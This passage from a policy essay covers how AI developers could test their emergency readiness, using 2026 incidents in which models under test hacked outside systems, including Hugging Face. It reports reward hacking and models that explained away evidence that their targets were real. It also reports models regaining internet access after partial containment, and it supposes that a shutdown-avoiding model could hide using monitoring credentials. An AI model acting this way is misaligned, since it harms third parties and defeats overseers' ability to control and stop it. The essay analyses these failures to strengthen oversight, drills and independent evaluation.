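Someone had described each failure in advance, at least in general terms. The Hugging Face break-in was an extreme example of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by means its developers did not intend. About a decade earlier, OpenAI had published a well-known example in which a program playing a boat-racing game circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. Anthropic traced its break-ins partly to the models explaining away evidence that their targets were real and being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. It had reported both behaviors in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model.

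This record is less impressive than it looks, because developers describe so many kinds of bad behaviour that almost any failure will resemble one of them. The descriptions also named behaviours without the steps by which they could cause harm, so they were not full threat models. A useful threat model would have included the possibility that an AI model might treat a real company as part of the exercise if an outside firm left the test connected to the internet. Someone could then have checked the connection.

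None of the companies' accounts suggests that describing a failure made them do less about it, as substitution would require, and Anthropic's suggests the opposite. Anthropic was worried about reward hacking, so it froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty. It later trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating, and in simulations this model attacked outside systems far more readily than Anthropic's ordinary models did. The experiment supports the view that finding and fixing bad environments prevented some harm, though Anthropic ran it on its own models and the attacks were simulated.

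Both companies also had working safeguards on their public products that, by their own accounts, would have caught the break-ins. They had turned these off for the tests to find out what the models could do without them. That is a good reason not to block a model's actions during a test, but developers should still monitor them.

### Which incidents become public

Nearly all the dates in the table come from the companies themselves. The Philadelphia police would probably never have known that an AI model had written to them, and the organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. A company that never searched its old transcripts would have no seven-month delay to report, so Anthropic looks worse in the table partly because it searched. The scores for outbreak detection have the same flaw.

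Outside organisations provide some checks. Hugging Face published its own account, METR and Redwood Research investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models, and the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its tests of a Claude model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing. But outsiders often have to wait for the details. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had promised a technical report but had not given a date. OpenAI published it on 26 August, five weeks after the disclosure.

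A proposed American law would do little to change this. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the Hugging Face break-in. It would require large developers to be able to throttle or shut down their most powerful models on a government order, so they would need a working capacity and not just a document. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report only a short list of events, and only if they happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing." The reporting rule would therefore not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during structured testing.

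None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so they are weak evidence of how a company would cope with one. OpenAI could spend days investigating because its other systems still worked and the models were trying to get test answers. A model trying to avoid shutdown could have used the monitoring credentials to hide.

### Pauses by choice and under pressure

Anthropic also paused work in 2026 when no emergency forced it to. In February it discarded three days of a model's training after seeing signs of reward hacking. As part of the security drive that began in April, its product teams stopped developing most new features. Teams that had moved to security work had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old work, and most had done so by early summer.

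After finding the break-ins in July, Anthropic paused riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI were slowing or pausing some training and releases, but neither was stopping. These pauses are evidence of readiness because they show that Anthropic's managers can delay large projects and get staff to comply.

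However, managers planned the April pause in product work. They could pick the date and warn staff, and the only effect on customers was a longer wait for new features. Managers would have none of these advantages in an emergency.

Anthropic had much less choice in June 2026. B2B News' *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (2026) reports that the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, which it had released only days earlier, and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, so it can evidently withdraw a released model at short notice, although apparently not for foreign users alone. But its staff did not have to make the hardest part of the decision, because officials had already judged the situation urgent.

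OpenAI's staff had to make that decision themselves in July and then find everything they needed to switch off. On 23 July, four days after the alert, they reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the break-in. They stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 29 July, they found one more version from the same family still running.

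## How an AI developer could test its readiness

If users start sharing a jailbreak for a company's most capable public model on a Saturday night, someone has to be able to withdraw the model and know how quickly to do it. The public frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't name that person or set a deadline. A company could write down a job title and a number of minutes in an afternoon, but it would need tests to find out whether that person answers the phone and whether the deadline is realistic.

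*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists the steps of a response as detection, verification, containment, neutralising the threat and recovery. The framework is for far worse disasters, in which regaining control of an AI system is extremely costly or impossible, but the same order works for a jailbreak. The table below adds a decision and a report to the government, and its time limits are illustrative. The limits for the first five steps run from when an outsider reports the problem, and the 90 days for repairs run from the end of the incident or drill.

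| Step | Observable result | Time limit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | An employee who can open an incident replies to the report | 15 minutes | Surprise report through the ordinary customer channel |
| Someone judges it | The on-call lead records a severity level and the evidence for it | 30 minutes | Surprise drill, and replays of old alerts |
| Someone decides | A named person approves or refuses a restriction | 45 minutes | Out-of-hours calls, and a tabletop exercise with the real executives |
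| Engineers contain it | The jailbreak fails on every route customers use | 90 minutes | Timed rollback on the live system |
| The company tells the government | An official confirms receipt and can repeat the main facts | 4 hours | Call to the official's duty line, marked as an exercise |
| The model returns | Someone outside the repair team tries the jailbreak and fails | None | Attack on the repaired version |
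| The company fixes the causes | The original fault does not recur | 90 days | Repeat of the drill that exposed it |

A developer can base its time limits on past performance. Kyaw and colleagues gave New York's hospitals one minute to mask the patient and ten to isolate them, because the medians in earlier drills had been 1.5 and 8.5 minutes. When staff did mask or isolate a patient, they met each limit less than half the time. But a drill could count as successful however long they took. A developer that scored itself that way could take hours to respond to a jailbreak and still pass, so a late response should count as a failure.

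The speed of the harm is a better basis for a response-time target when it can be estimated. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, and the models read 956 stored secrets in that time. If the models read them at a steady rate, a response that began after 90 minutes would have limited the number to about 260.

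### From the first report to a judgement

A test should start with the people who would first receive a real report. In the bird flu drills, security guards, receptionists or registrars did the symptom screening in 36 of 68 cases. The equivalent at an AI developer is probably a customer support worker, or whoever reads the company's messages on social media. A tester posing as a customer could send a worrying transcript to the ordinary support address at 11 pm on a Saturday and time the response. Planting an alert directly with the security team would not test the handover from support to security, and a failed handover between teams contributed to the Hugging Face break-in.

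The transcript has to look dangerous without being dangerous, so testers could invent a pathogen and a procedure that would not work.

A fast response is no use if the person responding misjudges the problem, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June when they let the test behind the break-in continue. A company can test judgement with little effort by replaying old alerts to staff who did not handle them the first time. Suppose it replays 20 alerts, five of them serious. One on-call lead escalates all 20, which catches every serious alert but also wakes an executive for the 15 that were not serious. Another escalates three, all serious, and misses two. The company needs to record both missed alerts and needless escalations, because staff who expect a drill at any moment have a reason to escalate everything.

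The written record matters too. Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, proposes that responders begin by preserving logs and recording which version of the model was running, and that they separate their observations from their interpretations. In a preliminary report, they would rank the competing explanations and state their confidence in each. An assessor can check all of this after a drill. Xiyue offers the proposal as an early draft, and it is too slow for a spreading jailbreak, because verification takes up most of the first day and officials decide on the second. But its advice to pause access early, before anyone is sure of the cause, would suit the Saturday night well.

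### The person who decides

Someone outside the response team could call the decision-maker once a week at a random hour. The caller would describe a case in one paragraph, then ask the decision-maker to make a decision and log in to the system that approves a shutdown. A call like this takes about ten minutes. A decision-maker who answers promptly but has left a security key at the office fails the test. The surprise calls to American health departments revealed the same kind of gap.

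The company can also reduce its dependence on reaching an executive quickly. Gruetzemacher recommends "circuit-breakers" for accidental losses of control, meaning automatic interventions that are set up in advance and can be quickly reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse. An AI developer could give its on-call engineer standing authority to restrict a model for four hours without asking anyone. A delay in reaching an executive would then prolong the restriction instead of the exposure to risk. False alarms would become more common, and each would cut off paying customers, so the company would have to accept in advance that some restrictions will prove unnecessary.

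Executives still have to decide what happens after four hours. That decision has no obvious right answer, so a tabletop exercise suits it. In the scenario, engineers might be 60% sure that the transcript is genuine, a hospital chain might depend on the model, and the older version might be less safe in some other way. The participants should be the people who would make the real decision. If the chief executive says "I would call our cloud provider", the facilitator should ask them to make the call. The exercise should produce a record of how long the decision took and who made it, along with a rule for next time, such as restricting the model first whenever two engineers independently reproduce the answer.

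Drills can end up being just for show. Managers want to pass, so they tend to choose a convenient date and a scenario that suits the plan. Staff also learn to recognise a test, which Kyaw and colleagues list among the weaknesses of their own drills. Letting an outsider choose the time and scenario removes some of the temptation to make the drill easy. It also helps to increase the difficulty until the response fails. The tester might first make the decision-maker unavailable, then the deputy, and then the company's chat system. If the company copes with the first two but not the third, it has learned where its limit is.

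Managers should not punish individuals for failing a drill. A support worker who expects a reprimand will hide a slow response, and the company will lose the information it ran the drill to get. The company should instead penalize managers who leave a known fault unrepaired.

### Withdrawing a live model

To contain a problem, the company needs to know whether its engineers can remove a model from service and how long that takes. In April 2025, OpenAI had an acceptable earlier version of GPT-4o ready, and restoring it took about 24 hours. Customers may reach a model through an app, a programming interface or another company's cloud service, so someone has to try the jailbreak on every route.

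Responders can also wrongly believe they have finished, as OpenAI's did in July when they overlooked one version of the models behind the break-in. To test for this, organisers could secretly start one extra copy of a harmless model under the same label and see whether the responders find it.

Large internet companies have long broken their own systems on purpose to test them. From about 2010, Netflix ran a program called Chaos Monkey, which switched off randomly chosen servers in its live service, so engineers had to build software that could keep working without any one of them. The program ran during office hours, when staff could fix whatever went wrong. Netflix later rehearsed the loss of an entire region of Amazon's cloud. When a real failure hit a region in September 2015, Netflix reported only a brief disruption and credited the rehearsals. This is the company's own account, though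 customers would have noticed a long outage.

The software company GitLab shows what can happen without such tests. In January 2017 an engineer accidentally deleted data from a live database, and the company discovered that none of its five methods of backing up and copying data had been working reliably. It lost about six hours of customers' data. A single attempt to restore a backup earlier could have revealed the problem.

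Live tests can cause harm. In October 2021 a Facebook engineer ran a command meant to check the capacity of the network that links the company's data centres. A safety tool should have blocked the command but had a bug, and the command disconnected all the data centres. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for about six hours. An AI developer that withdrew its main model for practice could interrupt a customer's medical or security work.

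Software engineers usually limit the risk of a live test by starting small. The developer could first switch 1% of traffic to the older model on a weekday morning, with a written condition for stopping, such as a doubling of failed requests, and then move to larger shares and less convenient hours. Staff should treat every alert as real until a controller with verified authority says otherwise, because drills that lead them to dismiss a real Saturday report as another exercise are worse than no drills at all.

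A test on 1% of traffic can't show that the older model could handle all of it, so the company should also time any full withdrawal it is forced to make. Anthropic disabled two models for all customers in June 2026, and a minute-by-minute record of that would be as useful as several rehearsals.

The rehearsal may also expose a problem specific to AI developers, which is that engineers who use the company's own model to write code or search logs could lose those tools when they withdraw it. Facebook's engineers had a similar problem in the 2021 outage, which disabled many of the internal tools they normally used to investigate outages.

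### Telling the government and starting again

California's law gives a company 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a company can meet that deadline with an email that nobody reads until Monday. A better test is whether an official confirms receipt and can repeat what happened, what the company has done, and what it does not yet know. The exercise has to involve the agency, and callers should clearly identify it as an exercise, since a convincing false report of a biological threat could trigger a real response. Officials would be less surprised than the company's staff, but the exercise would still show whether the phone number is current and whether anyone answers at 3 am.

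The table sets no time limit for restarting because the main danger is restarting too soon. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat recreates the conditions that made containment necessary. OpenAI did something close to this in July. It resumed testing after blocking only the routes it knew about, and the models soon got back onto the internet. Before a restart, someone who did not work on the repair should repeat the original attack and try several variations.

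Three months later, an outsider should pick some of the faults that the company has marked as fixed and rerun the tests that exposed them. Greater Manchester Police had a year to act after the Winchester Accord drill showed that its duty officer was overloaded, and a second drill at six months would have shown that nothing had changed.

### If someone is stealing the weights

Withdrawing a public model does not disable a copy on a thief's computer. If the alert concerns a model's weights, responders have to interrupt the transfer before it finishes, and the time they have depends on how fast the thief can copy. If the weights fill two terabytes, the copy takes about 4.4 hours at one gigabit per second and about 27 minutes at ten. A decision within 45 minutes would be soon enough for the slower transfer but too late for the faster one, so the on-call engineer would need the authority to cut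 the connection at once.

A company can test this without risking the weights by hiring testers to send a file of random data, the same size as the weights, along a route that a thief might use. The clock would stop when somebody interrupts the transfer or when it finishes.

If a thief has finished copying the model, most of the remaining work is notifying others, including the government, cloud providers that might unknowingly host the model, and other developers who may face the same thief. A tabletop exercise can show whether executives agree on who should notify them. The EU's code allows five days for the first report of a theft, much longer than a thief would need to start using the model.

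### What a run of successes proves

If a company passes each drill with probability p, and the drills are independent, it will pass n drills in a row with probability pⁿ. A company with a true success rate of 74% would pass ten in a row only about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so ten straight passes give 95% confidence that the rate is above about 74%. The table gives this lower limit for other numbers of drills and shows how much one failure reduces it.

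| Drills | Success rate above, if all pass | Success rate above, if one fails | Time needed at one per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 25% | 1 year |
| 10 | 74% | 61% | 2.5 years |
| 30 | 90% | 85% | 7.5 years |
| 59 | 95% | 92% | Nearly 15 years |

Tests of single steps take little effort, so a developer can run them often enough to get convincing numbers, which it can't do with full drills. Suppose a company makes 52 weekly calls to its decision-maker, 12 monthly rollbacks and four surprise drills of the whole response in a year, and all of them succeed. It can be confident that the decision-maker answers more than 94% of the time and that rollbacks work more than 78% of the time, but only that the whole response works more than 47% of the time. The calls can't make up for the small number of drills, because a chain of steps that each work 95% of the time fails far more often than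 any one of them.

The calculation is also valid only if the company counts every drill. A company that passed 74% of its drills and kept drilling would, on average, get its first ten passes in a row after about 74 drills. If it published only those ten, it would look much readier than it is. An outsider should register each drill before it happens, so that the failures stay in the record.

It is also hard to make the calls independent. If 59 calls go to the same ten people, and each person either always hears the phone at night or never does, the calls provide about as much information as ten calls would. Over the year, those people may leave and the company will probably replace the model and much of the software around it, so the early results may no longer describe the organisation.

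The main difficulty in testing readiness is that emergencies are rare and varied. Drills cover only scenarios that somebody has thought of, and the next real emergency may not be among them. Suppose a company handles rehearsed kinds of incident correctly 95% of the time and unrehearsed kinds 40% of the time. If three in ten real emergencies are of an unrehearsed kind, it will handle about 79% of emergencies correctly (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40). Even after a thousand successful jailbreak drills, the company would not know its success rate on unrehearsed kinds or how often they occur. Netflix could learn a great deal from Chaos Monkey because servers fail constantly and in similar ways. An AI company's executives may face only one serious emergency in several years, and it may be nothing like the previous one.

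This is a good reason to distrust a percentage but a weaker one to stop drilling, because many emergencies call for the same steps. Whether the cause is a jailbreak, a theft or a model that attacks a customer, somebody will have to answer the phone, make a decision and switch something off. Before its 2021 outage, Facebook had often practised losing a data centre or a whole region, but never the network connecting them all. Its engineers wrote afterwards that the drills had still helped them restore services without another collapse, because they had practised managing the sudden return of traffic. If an outsider drew scenarios at random from a long and changing list, staff would be more likely to practise the shared steps and less likely to memorise one script.

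Drills are also much better at finding faults than at confirming readiness. If a fault makes the response fail one time in five, ten drills have an 89% chance of exposing it. If it makes the response fail one time in twenty, the chance is only 40%, so a developer could easily pass all ten drills and still have the fault.

### Who should watch

A developer that runs, scores and publicises its own drills can easily overstate its readiness. The late 2026 agreements that placed outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are the most promising solution so far, although neither company set them up to test emergency response.

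Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Observers with that access could compare the logs of a drill with the official report and check whether a fault marked as fixed had actually been fixed.

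METR publishes its own findings and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove material in certain agreed categories, and Anthropic decides what belongs in them. In the first results, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help its rivals move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted, so readers can discount the conclusions accordingly, though they still can't check them.

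Response times from a drill should be easier to publish than that evidence, because a rival would gain almost nothing from learning, for example, that Anthropic took 70 minutes to withdraw a model.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 16 November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

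Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests of how models behave. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under a rule like that, a drill involving an unreleased model would be left out of the public report, even though the Hugging Face break-in began in internal testing. But the full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

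Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that worked inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz quotes a further condition that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The choice of measurements in a drill is therefore important, because an engineer's remark that "nobody knew who was in charge" might never reach the public, but a log entry showing two hours without a decision could support the same finding.

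OpenAI's four assessors will mostly study the models' behaviour and the systems that monitor it, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The announced subjects don't include how fast the company responds to an emergency. Yet Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a company's response to concerning behaviour as one example of why outside evaluators need to work within the company.

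Adding readiness to these assessments would be fairly simple. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. A developer could claim that it can restrict any public model within 90 minutes, at any hour, and evaluators would then test that claim at an hour they choose.

Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the examiners who work inside banks, but METR is there by Anthropic's agreement and lacks the legal authority that bank examiners have. By 15 December 2026, Anthropic aims to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A government could go further and choose the evaluators itself, or require a minimum number of surprise drills. Until a government does so, companies can decline to have an observer, including the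 companies that most need one.

### What to publish

Companies can object that published results would help attackers. A report that the night shift in one office takes three hours to respond would certainly interest a thief. But that detail can wait until the company has repaired the fault, and most of what the public needs is less sensitive. A company could publish a statement such as this one, with invented figures:

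> We ran 12 surprise drills this year and met every time limit in nine. The slowest response took 3 hours 40 minutes. The drills exposed 14 faults. Outside testers have confirmed that 11 are fixed, and the other three are past their deadline.

An attacker would learn from it that the company sometimes responds slowly, which the public record of incidents already suggests. A customer or regulator would learn whether performance is improving and whether managers finish repairs. The embedded evaluators could hold the details. A fixed publication deadline, like the three months the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended for exercise reports, would stop the company from delaying publication until the results are good.

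METR has shown that an organisation can describe its own weaknesses without revealing much sensitive detail. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and ran up substantial charges, and that in May others probed its systems, including an internal data source it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information. It called both incidents near misses, published them so that others could see what such attacks look like, and spent more on security. The attacks also warn that an evaluator holding a list of a developer's unrepaired faults is itself a target for theft. The developer should keep the full list on its own systems and let the evaluators read it there.

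Somani and colleagues recommend that governments set up disclosure channels and safeguards for whistleblowers at AI developers. An engineer who sees a manager record a failed drill as a pass should be able to tell the evaluators without risking their job.

### The time that drills take

The programme described above takes fairly little staff time, about 1,060 hours a year, or some 60% of one person's working year. The 52 calls take 17 hours (two people for ten minutes each), the twelve rollbacks 120 (five engineers for two hours), the four surprise drills 320 (20 people for four hours), and the two tabletop exercises 72 (12 executives for three hours). The estimate doubles the total to allow for preparation and review. Some safety staff would say that this time is better spent on preventing emergencies, but if the 150 or so engineers whom Anthropic moved to security and related work in 2026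 shared it, each would spend about seven hours a year.

The estimate excludes repairs, which would cost far more. But if a company finds that its shutdown system misses one route to the model, it would want to fix that anyway, and much of that work also helps prevent incidents. Anthropic's search after the Hugging Face break-in led it to halt its cybersecurity evaluations and investigate why its models had behaved that way.

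The objection is strongest for stolen weights. No response can retrieve a copy once a thief has it, so an extra hour spent making theft harder is probably worth more than an extra hour rehearsing the response. The objection is weaker for jailbreaks, because users keep finding them despite years of work on prevention, and a quick restriction can still limit the harm.

Hours are also a poor measure of the burden of testing if the same five specialists design the safeguards, answer the alerts and run the drills. A small developer in that position could begin with the weekly calls and the replays of old alerts, which need little of the specialists' time, and put off live rollbacks until it has trained someone else to run them.
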